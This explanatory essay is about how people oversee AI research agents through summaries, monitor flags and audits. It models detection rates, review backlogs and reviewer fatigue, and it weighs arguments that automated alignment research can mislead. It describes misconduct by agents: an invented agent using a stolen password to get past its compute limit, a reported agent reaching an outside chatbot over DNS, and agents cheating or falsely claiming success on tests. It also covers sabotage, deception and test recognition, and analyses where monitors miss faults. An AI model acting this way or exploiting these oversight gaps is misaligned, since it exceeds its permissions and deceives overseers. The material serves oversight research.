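# Human oversight of AI research teams through summaries and flagged cases

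## What it means to oversee AI research through summaries and flagged cases

AI companies now hand much of the research and engineering behind their next AI systems to agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An overseer is a person responsible for checking the agents' work and conduct, with the power to correct or stop them. Agents produce far more than overseers can read, so overseers mostly read summaries and look closely only at the few cases that automated monitors flag. In Foster's terms, people oversee ordinary software by giving it commands, and oversee agents by deciding where to direct their attention.

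The plan to have AI systems do AI research while people check the results dates back to at least 2023. That year, OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, said it wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The two leaders wrote that existing methods depended on human supervision and that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Leike, now at Anthropic, still thinks it is "much easier" to build a trustworthy researcher of about human ability than to align a superhuman system directly. The Superalignment team no longer exists, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" and was still working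 towards an automated AI researcher, under human supervision, by March 2028.

### One week in an invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether it can throw away half of its training text without making its next language model worse at arithmetic. On Monday morning Ruth, an engineer, gives the question to two hundred AI agents, along with a budget of computing time and a list of the systems they may access. (Ruth, her laboratory and the numbers in this example are fictitious.) Some agents write code to filter the text, some train small models on what remains, some run the arithmetic tests, and others write up the results. An AI research team is a group of agents that divides up research work like this, and Ruth is this team's overseer.

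Every agent leaves a transcript of its run, a full record of the instructions it received, its reasoning where visible, its actions and their results. Some researchers call this a "trajectory". By Wednesday night, Ruth's team has produced 3,000 transcripts. A single one can fill hundreds of pages because it includes the files the agent opened and the error messages it received.

Ruth will read almost none of this. Another model condenses the transcripts, often in several rounds, into a summary, which is a short report of one run or many. Sometimes the agent that did the work writes the summary instead. Ruth's summary is twelve pages long, and according to its first page, the laboratory can drop half the text without hurting arithmetic performance.

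Meanwhile a monitor, an AI model that looks for transcripts that seem wrong or harmful, goes through all 3,000. It marks 60 of them. Such a mark is a flag, and it means only that a transcript may need attention. An agent clearing out its own temporary files can look a lot like an agent destroying evidence. A further automated pass discards 54 of the flags and sends six to Ruth. In real laboratories too, most flags never reach a person: at Anthropic about 50 cases a week do, out of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

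On Friday Ruth reads the twelve pages and opens four of the six cases. She investigates each one, which means she goes back to the transcript, the code and the data until she knows what happened. Three of the four turn out to be false alarms. In her remaining hour she opens two more transcripts, chosen at random from all 3,000. This random audit is the only part of her week in which no model has chosen what she sees.

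Ruth's manager wants to know how many errors this process catches, so over the next three months he hides 50 known errors, called planted flaws, in the agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the method's use in American airport security, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds to see how often they spot them. The monitor flags 30 of the 50 flaws. The automated pass forwards 20 of those, Ruth has time to open 15, and she recognises the error in 10. The monitor alone therefore catches 60% of the flaws, while end-to-end detection, the share caught after every stage including the human one, is 20%.

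Unlike the rest, five of the lost flaws were in cases that Ruth opened and let through. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Each case came with a short, plausible explanation written by a machine, and Ruth was reviewing them on a Friday afternoon.

### Sound research and acceptable conduct

Ruth is checking whether the research is sound, meaning whether the laboratory can drop half its text. She is also checking whether the agents behaved acceptably, meaning whether they kept to their permissions and gave an honest account of what they did. Passing one check doesn't imply passing the other.

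The flagged case that was not a false alarm happened on Tuesday, when an agent used up its allowance of computing time, found another team's password in a shared settings file, and used it to run the remaining tests. The tests were sound. Ruth reran them with proper permission and got the same numbers, so the finding stands, but the agent still broke into another team's account.

In another version of the story, every agent keeps to its permissions and records everything it does, but a third of the arithmetic test questions also appear, word for word, in the half of the text that the laboratory kept. The small models have memorised the answers, so their scores are very weak evidence of what the discarded text was worth. A monitor that looks for misconduct has nothing to flag, even though the conclusion is worthless. Unsound work of this kind can look finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI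 agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes assignments at OpenAI that appeared complete but contained mistakes needing substantial human correction.

Ruth judges soundness mostly from the summary and conduct mostly from the flags. She will miss the memorised answers if the summary leaves out the overlap between test and training text. A summary of research findings would seldom mention whose account paid for the computing, so she will miss the stolen password unless a monitor flags it.

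Sabotage fails on both counts, and it is the main worry of Pistillo and colleagues. They fear that a misaligned agent, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could corrupt the training or testing of later systems. If an agent had copied the test questions into the training text on purpose, the data would look the same as after an honest mistake. Ruth could find the error by examining the data, but to learn whether it was deliberate she would have to read the transcript, and even there the reasoning may be missing or misleading.

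### The capacity gap

A more diligent Ruth would do only slightly better. The capacity gap is the difference between what agents produce and what overseers can read, keep pace with and understand. It consists of gaps in volume, speed and skill.

Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI measures its agents' work in agent workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI found, they were doing 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. In November, the company published a figure of 5.7.

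The sources differ slightly on what that last number is measured against. Pistillo and colleagues give it per workday of human labour in one place and per researcher per day in another. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives it per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May level. If Infobae is right, the ratio to human workdays is higher still, because people take weekends off. Infobae also reports that two thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once at their daily peaks.

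Agent hours are a poor measure of how much there is to read, though, because an agent may spend an hour waiting for a training run to finish or writing enough text to fill a book. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, gives a better idea of the amount. An open question about these equations was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. To produce what Pistillo and colleagues describe as a machine-verified resolution, OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all full-time.

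Simple assumptions give an estimate in the same range. At three quarters of an English word per token, 130 billion tokens come to about 97 billion words. Someone who reads 220 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,700 years to read them all. The average output of each of the 10,000 agents is about ten million words, which would take the same reader more than four months.

Nobody needs to read all the transcripts to find out whether a machine-verified proof is right. A computer program has checked every step, so mathematicians can concentrate on whether the formal statement captures the original problem. But the transcripts are still the main evidence of what 10,000 agents did on OpenAI's computers for 88 hours, which the proof check doesn't cover. Most AI research can't be verified this way, since no program can certify that an experiment measured what its designer thought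 it measured. Human review is under pressure in ordinary engineering too. The Decoder reports that code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it enters the shared code, has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

The gap in speed would remain even if the volume were small, because agents act before a person looks. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a remedy. Their example is an incident disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, and the run ended 2.5 hours later. Nearly all of the delay came after the review began, so a quicker monitor would have made little difference.

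Some monitors check each action before it runs. According to Mint, Anthropic uses one for all its agents' actions on its main platform. This narrows the gap in speed for any single harmful action that the monitor detects. Pistillo and colleagues object that such monitors generally stop only the individual action, so the agent can go on looking for another way to do the same thing. A company could instead make its agents wait for a person at every important step, but this would slow the work. They cite an Anthropic estimate that sessions with Claude, the company's AI model, already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. As agents improve, more work is lost during each hour of waiting, and the temptation to remove the person grows.

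A laboratory can deal with volume by hiring more reviewers or slowing its agents down, but neither helps an overseer who lacks the skill to understand the work. Ruth knows what an arithmetic test is and can see why memorised answers spoil it. If the agents had come back with a new training method based on mathematics she never studied, reading all 3,000 transcripts would not have helped her judge it.

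The gap in skill currently looks narrower than the other two, at least on the companies' own evidence. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An overseer who can correct an agent presumably understands much of what it is doing. But Pistillo and colleagues quote a company's admission that its teams may "accept code changes they don't fully understand", and Infobae reports that one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in research ideas for much longer.

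Pistillo and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow as agents take over more abstract work. Ruth chose the question herself on Monday, so on Friday she at least knew what the answer was for. If agents choose the questions, an overseer may be unable to tell which goals the research serves, or why.

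## Calculations: how much a small team can catch

Ruth's manager could count the flaws she missed because he had planted them. Nobody knows the number of real faults, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of how many a small team could find. Suppose the agents at a larger laboratory, also invented, produce 1,000,000 transcripts a week. Ten of these are bad, meaning they contain a serious error or a harmful act. The reviewers have time to read 50 transcripts a week.

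### Ten bad transcripts in a million

The laboratory's monitor catches 90% of bad transcripts, so it flags nine of the ten. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,990 good ones, which adds about 1,000 false flags. The reviewers have 1,009 flags and no way of knowing which nine are real. If they pick 50 at random each week, they will find an average of 50 × 9/1,009, or about 0.45, bad transcripts a week, and in roughly five weeks out of eight they will find none.

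People tend to forget how rare bad cases are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what it means for computer security. His example is a small network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the rate of the monitor above, only about 2% are real. Axelsson thought a security officer would soon learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false.

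The general formula for precision, the share of flags that are real, is

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of transcripts that are bad, t is the share of bad ones that the monitor flags and f is the share of good ones that it flags. With the invented numbers, precision is about 0.9%.

The invented monitor is very good, since it is 900 times as likely to flag a bad transcript as a good one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that look for agents following an attacker's planted instructions. One detector gave a hijacked run a higher score than a harmless one 88% of the time, but when 2% of runs were hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. That implies it was only about four times as likely to flag a hijacked run as a harmless one. If bad runs were as rare as 1 in 100,000,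 the same detector would raise roughly 25,000 false alerts for every true one.

A stricter threshold would cut the false alerts but miss more attacks. Real companies seem to set strict thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues cite a rate of one to two flags per thousand transcripts at Anthropic, close to the invented monitor's rate. But a low flag rate alone doesn't show how many bad transcripts the monitor catches. Published tests don't help much either, because bad cases are far too common in them. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples.

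The invented laboratory adds a second filter, another model that rereads every flagged transcript and keeps 80% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. About 57 flags remain, of which 7.2 are real. The reviewers read 50 of the 57, so they open 6.3 bad transcripts a week instead of 0.45. If they recognise the problem in 70% of these, they catch 4.4 of the original ten.

| Stage | Bad transcripts left | Good transcripts left |
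|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Kept by the second filter | 7.2 | about 50 |
| Opened by a reviewer | 6.3 | about 44 |
| Recognised as bad | 4.4 | – |

Someone can act on a bad transcript only if the monitor flags it, the filter keeps it, a reviewer has time to open it, and the reviewer sees what is wrong. Multiplying the rates for these four stages gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.87 × 0.7, so the team catches about 44% of bad transcripts. Even if each stage worked 90% of the time, the team would still miss about a third of them.

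The most useful improvement depends on whether the laboratory has its second filter. Before it did, a monitor that caught all ten bad transcripts would have raised the number of these that reviewers opened only from 0.45 to 0.50, while either halving the false flags or doubling the staff would have nearly doubled it. Once the filter is in place, extra staff add little. With 100 readings a week the reviewers could open all 57 flags, but they would catch only 5.0 bad transcripts instead of 4.4. Better recognition would help more, since reviewers who never missed a problem would catch 6.3.

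Suppose the laboratory produces twice as many transcripts and its reviewers, working without the filter, still read 50 flags. The share of bad transcripts they find halves, whether or not the agents become more reliable. If the agents become reliable enough that the number of bad transcripts stays at ten, there are twice as many false flags and reviewers find half as many bad transcripts. If the number of bad transcripts doubles to 20, reviewers find only as many as before.

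### What random audits can find

Everything so far depends on the monitor and the filter. A random audit doesn't, which is its main attraction. If a fraction p of transcripts is bad and reviewers draw n of them by chance, the probability that the sample contains at least one bad transcript is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because each draw misses with probability 1 − p, and all n draws have to miss for the audit to come up empty. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad transcript, reviewers need about 3/p cases.

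For the invented laboratory, p is 1 in 100,000, so it would need 300,000 reviews. At 50 a week, that takes about 115 years. The first bad transcript would probably turn up earlier, after 38 years on average, but that is still too slow to be practical. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad transcript they draw. If they recognise only 70%, the laboratory would need almost 430,000 reviews.

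The same formula shows how little a clean audit proves. If reviewers read 50 random transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/50, or 6%. In a week of 1,000,000 transcripts, up to about 60,000 could still be bad. A year of clean weekly audits, covering 2,600 transcripts, lowers the limit to about 1,150 bad transcripts per million.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked as well as how many patients they studied. In an AI laboratory, the recognition rate measures how thoroughly reviewers looked. The limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings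 of investigating safety signals* notes that drug companies use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale, which can make them look more common than they are. Likewise, fifty clean transcripts suggest only that a rate much above 6% is unlikely, not that 6% of transcripts are bad.

Audits work well for frequent faults. If a broken script spoils one run in twenty, a random sample of 50 transcripts has a 92% chance of including at least one spoiled run. Audits are also the most direct way to find a kind of fault that the monitor never flags. If 2% of transcripts contain invented test results and the monitor doesn't recognize them, reviewers who read only flagged cases could go for years without finding out. Reading 50 random transcripts a week would give them a 95% chance of drawing at least one affected transcript within three weeks.

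*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows the benefit of also reviewing unflagged cases. It simulates SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, with AI flagging possible payment errors and people correcting them. When the AI's detection rate was cut from 80% to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached the error target if people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. The combined approach could still miss errors, because nobody looked again at a flagged case after a reviewer had failed to correct it. A laboratory can avoid this by drawing its audit from all transcripts, including those a reviewer has already cleared.

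Audits are more efficient if the laboratory samples more heavily where faults are likely. The second filter discards about 950 flags a week, of which 1.8 are real, a fault rate of roughly 0.19%. This is almost 200 times the rate among all transcripts. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the filter's mistakes, reviewers need to check about 1,600 discarded flags, which takes 32 weeks. That is slow, but much shorter than 115 years.

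A laboratory also has to choose cases deliberately to measure how often reviewers or monitors catch faults. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of 100 items in their natural proportions: 95 routine, three borderline and two defective. With only two defects, missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. She suggests testing 40 items of each kind and then reweighting the results to match the real mix. The laboratory can also plant as many flaws as it needs to get enough defective cases.

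### Backlogs

Until now, the reviewers have thrown away any flags they couldn't read by the end of the week. If they keep those flags instead, the backlog grows by seven a week, because even with the second filter, 57 arrive and people read 50. After a year the backlog holds about 370 cases, more than seven weeks' work.

A team that can only just keep up will also have long delays. In the simplest model of a queue, flags arrive at random moments, one team works through them in order, and review times vary around an average in a standard way (statisticians call it exponential). The average time from a flag to the end of its review is then

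1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If the team can review 50 cases a week and 45 arrive, the delay is 0.2 weeks, or one working day. If 49 arrive, it is a full week. Those four extra flags make the delay five times as long because the team can review only one more case a week than arrives, so it takes longer to work off a sudden bunch of flags. Above 50 arrivals a week, the backlog keeps growing.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for uneven review times. The wait before a review begins is the product of three factors:

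wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is arrivals divided by capacity, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. In the simple model c equals 1, so the middle factor is also 1. Review times for investigations of agents probably vary more than that, since a reviewer can dismiss many false flags in minutes but may need days for a real one. If c were 2, the total delay at 45 arrivals would rise from 0.2 weeks to almost half a week, even though the average review time stayed the same.

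All of these figures describe ordinary weeks. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags when people can process only about 50 a week. The surge alone would take 100 weeks to clear. But the usual flags would keep arriving, and if there were 45 a week, only five reviews a week would be left for the surge, which would then take 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, to clear.

No company would work through such a pile in order. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, but doubt this would be enough in a severe case. Flags from one incident would also tend to share a cause, so a reviewer who understood ten of them might be able to close thousands. Until then, agents that are still running can do more damage and set off more flags. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want governments to treat a sudden rise in review times as an alarm. They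 also worry that long delays will push companies to let agents handle incidents themselves, for instance by stopping jobs or cutting off access.

A team can also add to its own backlog by letting bad code through, which creates more cases to deal with later. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software teams of people and agents, and recalculates the backlog of cases for people in every short work cycle. The new backlog is the old one plus new cases minus finished ones, and never less than zero. The number of new cases depends on how much work the agents have done and how much technical debt, or accumulated poor code, the project has.

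The rule for which cases go to a person therefore has to match the number of people available. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, makes this point about the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight. It describes "human in the loop" as "a measurable property of the queueing system". When too many cases arrive, the options it gives are to add people, narrow the rule for what they have to see, block some kinds of action, or refuse actions by default. The last two keep the system safe but stop agents from doing work that may be good.

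### Pressure to remove the human step

Review also slows the research when an agent has to wait for a person before it can continue. Suppose a project takes 90 hours of agent work and ten hours of human approvals. If the agents become ten times as fast, the total falls from 100 hours to 19. If they become 100 times as fast, it falls to 10.9 hours, and making them even faster can't bring it below ten.

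This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl formulated in 1967 for machines with many processors. If a share p of the work can be spread over N processors, the greatest possible speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

and it can never exceed 1/(1 − p). In the project above p is 0.9, so the limit is a factor of ten. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI by treating agents as the processors and human thinking about the new parts of a task as the portion that can't be split up. Adding agents doesn't speed up that thinking.

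The law also shows why removing people becomes more tempting as the agents get faster. At the start, dropping the approvals would have saved ten hours out of 100, which few managers would think worth the risk. Once the agents are 100 times as fast, dropping them saves ten hours out of 10.9 and makes the project 12 times as fast. The approvals are as useful as before, but they now take up nearly all of the project's time. Pistillo and colleagues think competition adds to the temptation, because the companies expect that an early lead could become lasting once AI models help build their successors. If Claude sessions really spend 80% of their time waiting for people, removing every wait would make them up to five times as fast.

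A laboratory can get around some of this by running other projects while one waits for approval. Its agents then stay busy, though no single project finishes sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* connects this to Gustafson's law, which concerns doing more work in the same time rather than the same work in less time. But more projects produce more transcripts to review. The pressure to remove people also applies mainly to steps that hold up the work. Reading flags afterwards delays nobody, so a company has less reason to abolish it and is more likely to let the agents' output grow while the number of readings stays the same.

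### A reviewer who tires

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise 70% of bad transcripts however many they read, but real people get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the effect of that fatigue. In the model, a monitor, called a guard, gives every action that an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest wait for a person to review them. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer.

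Turan makes the reviewer perfectly reliable for the first C cases, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with every case until it reaches a floor of 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, cases so far − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th case, 80% at the 35th and 20% from the 65th onwards. In the formula, taking a break does not restore the catch rate.

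Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions that he had labelled by hand, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. A dangerous action could get through because the guard never sent it to the reviewer or because the reviewer was too tired to notice it. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything. With a capacity of ten, most dangerous actions got through either way, 56% under the best policy and 69% when the reviewer saw everything.

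Escalating more makes the outcome worse because the extra cases are the ones the guard rates as least risky. Reviewing most of them reveals nothing and leaves the reviewer more tired when a dangerous action comes up later. Past a certain point, this fatigue does more harm than the extra reviews prevent by catching a few dangerous actions. The result depends on the reviewer getting tired. When Turan ignored fatigue and counted a catastrophic mistake as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

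These results come from modelling, not from trials on people. Turan says the shape of his curve follows from his assumption that reliability only falls. The actions are few and deliberately difficult, and the labels are one person's judgement. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so he regards the shares of danger that got through as lower bounds. The model gives a good reason to think that a best escalation rate below 100% can exist, but a laboratory can't use it to find that rate.

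Reviewers may check less even if they never tire. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer finds fewer errors in each extra minute spent on a case than in the minute before, while every other case in the queue waits a minute longer. As the queue grows, it becomes rational for the reviewer to approve more low- and medium-risk cases without checking them and to spend less time even on risky ones. A manager who looked only at waiting times would not notice that the reviewer was checking less.

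In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the wider problem oversight saturation. As the capacity gap widens, checking becomes a formality. Automation bias is one cause, but reviewers also approve requests by reflex, stop paying attention and eventually lose the skills they need. They warn that oversight can weaken unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

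Its main remedy is a fixed limit on how much one reviewer handles in a given time, with lower limits possible for riskier work. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers are already saturated by comparing what they catch with plenty of time to what they catch under their normal load. This would also supply the measurements that Turan's model lacks.

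### Faults that share a cause

The 44% in the table relies on multiplying the catch rates of each stage as if their errors were independent. In practice, a bad transcript that gets past one stage is more likely to get past the next. Suppose half of the bad transcripts are obvious and every stage catches them all. The other half are subtle, and the monitor catches 80% of these, the filter 60% and the reviewers 40%. The average rates are still 90%, 80% and 70%. Leaving aside the limit on reading time, multiplying these averages gives an overall catch rate of 50%. The true rate is about 60%, but only 19% of the subtle transcripts are caught, and these would presumably include any deliberate sabotage.

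Shared errors do more harm when a laboratory relies on a second model to correct the first. The hypothetical filter was so useful because it removed 95% of the false flags. If the filter were a model similar to the monitor, it would wrongly flag many of the same transcripts. If it kept half of the false flags instead of 5%, the reviewers would catch 0.5 bad transcripts a week instead of 4.4. Shared errors also reduce the benefit of running two monitors side by side. If each misses 10% of bad transcripts independently, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same ones, together they still miss 10%. Reid and colleagues warn of correlated errors between AI judges and the systems they judge, and Pistillo and colleagues warn of blind spots that monitors share with agents.

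The other doubtful assumption is a fixed fault rate. An average of ten bad transcripts a week could also mean 520 in one week and none for the rest of the year, since agents that run on the same model can all make the same mistake at once. A cluster is easier to discover than scattered faults, but it will overwhelm a team that has planned for ten cases a week. The rule of three doesn't help, because clean audits done before a model change put no limit on the fault rate afterwards.

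The monitor's error rates can also change. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one set of agent runs did better than chance on a second set from a different source. The task was not too hard, because one detector design was almost perfect when they trained and tested it within the second set. Once fewer than about half of the agents' tool calls used tools from the training data, some of the better detectors fell behind the worse ones. A laboratory that gives its agents new tools would have to measure its monitor's error rates again before it could trust the 90% and 0.1% figures.

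## Arguments: can research be judged from a report of its results?

In the calculations, reviewers had a 70% chance of recognising a bad transcript once they had opened it. That is plausible for a stolen password, which anyone who looks in the right place can see, but even an expert with unlimited time can miss a mistaken conclusion. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such mistakes could defeat the plan to have agents do alignment research. They think a company could become convinced that a dangerous model is safe even if none of its agents tried to deceive anyone.

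In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps people make the next generation safe. This work produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment may be a long formal document or one person's judgement. If the estimated risk is low enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps with the research on its successor. The estimate also has to be calibrated. If assessors give each of 100 models a 2% chance of scheming, about two of them should be schemers.

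The argument that this could go wrong has four premises:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced model is safe. Assessing it takes judgements that have no clear test and that people tend to get wrong.
2. Research that depends on those judgements will contain errors that nobody detects, whether people or agents do it.
3. The errors will probably be harder to find in agents' work than in people's.
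4. In most sciences, later results expose such errors. In alignment, the company may have deployed a dangerous model by then.

### A report that deception has halved

Suppose Ruth's agents report that a new training method halves a model's rate of deception. They gave the model 1,000 test scenarios in which a lie would help it finish a task, and had another model judge its answers. After ordinary training the model lied in 120 scenarios, and after the new training it lied in 60. (These numbers are invented too.)

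Ruth can check much of this herself. She can rerun the agents' code unchanged, test the trained model on new scenarios, or ask a second team to rebuild everything from only a description of the method. The table shows which problems each check would normally expose.

| Problem | Rerun the code | Fresh scenarios | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents invented the numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
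| The method works only on the agents' own scenarios | No | Yes | Yes, with new scenarios |
| The training code contains a mistake | No | No | Usually |
| The agents reported one lucky result out of many | No | No | Yes |
| The test misses some kinds of deception | No | No | Only if the second team chooses its own test |
| The model recognises that it is in a test | No | No | No |

Ruth could be misled by luck, a narrow test or a mistaken assumption even if every sentence in the report were true.

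A useless method can look effective by luck, because two training runs of the same method rarely give the same result. Suppose the rate of deception after a useless method averages 12%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Such a method has about a 2.3% chance of scoring 6% or less. If the agents try 40 useless methods, the probability that at least one appears to halve deception is 1 − 0.977⁴⁰, or about 60%. The agents can describe that method's result accurately and leave out the other 39. Testing the same copy of the model on new scenarios wouldn't expose the problem, because that copy really does lie less. Training another copy with the same method would very probably show that the method doesn't work.

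A poor choice of test is harder to catch. If the judge counts only false statements, the new method may have taught the model to leave out inconvenient facts instead. In that case, the count falls by half but users are misled as often as before. Ruth might notice this if she read the model's answers, but a summary would normally contain only the count.

The agents may also have assumed that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use. If the new method taught it to recognise tests, it might lie in 6% of the test scenarios but as often as before in real use. A second team that made the same assumption would also get 6%, which would make Ruth more confident in a false conclusion.

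### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues describe the difference between these problems using a distinction from Leike's 2024 post *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

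Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. People can't say exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but they can recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise. Counting the lies in 1,000 answers is close to a crisp task, but deciding what the count implies about a more capable model, in a situation where it would gain much more by lying, is fuzzy and hard to supervise.

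They think alignment has more of these tasks than research on making models more capable. A team that wants a model to write better code can test the code, but a team that wants to know whether an advanced model would do serious harm can't safely give it the chance. The second team has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they prove.

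The history of science supports the claim that experts can be wrong together for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, the substance that 19th-century physicists thought light travelled through. But physicists gave it up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, so the example also shows that scientists can correct a shared mistake. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but argue that correction works best where ideas are easy to test, and that alignment may not allow enough time for it. They draw on Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), which suggests that alignment research may lack tasks whose outcomes safely provide feedback.

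How much this matters depends on what the laboratory does with Ruth's result. If it uses the method on an ordinary chatbot, users will run into the remaining lies and the laboratory can try again. If it relies on the result when deciding whether a much more capable model may help train its successor, it may not get another chance. Most decisions about current models probably resemble the chatbot case. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive.

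### How errors get in without deceit

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first generation of agents isn't scheming, and treat sabotage as a separate danger. Even if an agent doesn't want to mislead anyone, errors can enter through ordinary training. When people rate an agent's work, only the mistakes they notice lower the rating, so training removes those and leaves the rest. If Ruth's colleagues always marked down small samples but never asked whether a model could recognise a test, training would produce agents that use large samples and ignore test recognition.

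Reviewers may not think to look for mistakes that human researchers would seldom make. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that stores a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model under test can read. Other mistakes may be in arguments that people can't follow. The capacity gap and the errors that similar models share make such mistakes harder to catch.

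Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that current agents make this kind of error. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29%. These results show that agents sometimes give reviewers what they appear to want, but not that reviewers fail to notice, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Human researchers also write to please their reviewers. The claim that reviewed research by agents could contain more errors than comparable human research is therefore a prediction. Comparing the two kinds of work, with known errors in each, would test it directly.

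Even research with results that are easy to check depends on judgment calls. An agent that looks for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret ambiguous answers and what to include in the write-up. Ruth's summary might cover all of these choices in one line or leave them out.

### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong because it combines sound results badly. In another example from Bowkis and colleagues, agents write ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Little risk remains if the papers are independent, but the risk is much higher if they all depend on the same unproven theory of how agents behave.

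Suppose Ruth begins by thinking the model is as likely to be scheming as not, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers bring the probability of scheming down to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten papers assume the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. There is a 10% chance that this is false, and if it is, the papers are worthless and the probability of scheming is still 50%. The overall probability is then

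0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, which is roughly 50 times as high. Ten more papers of the same kind would barely lower it, since almost all of the remaining risk comes from the assumption. One good experiment on the assumption itself would be worth more than all of them.

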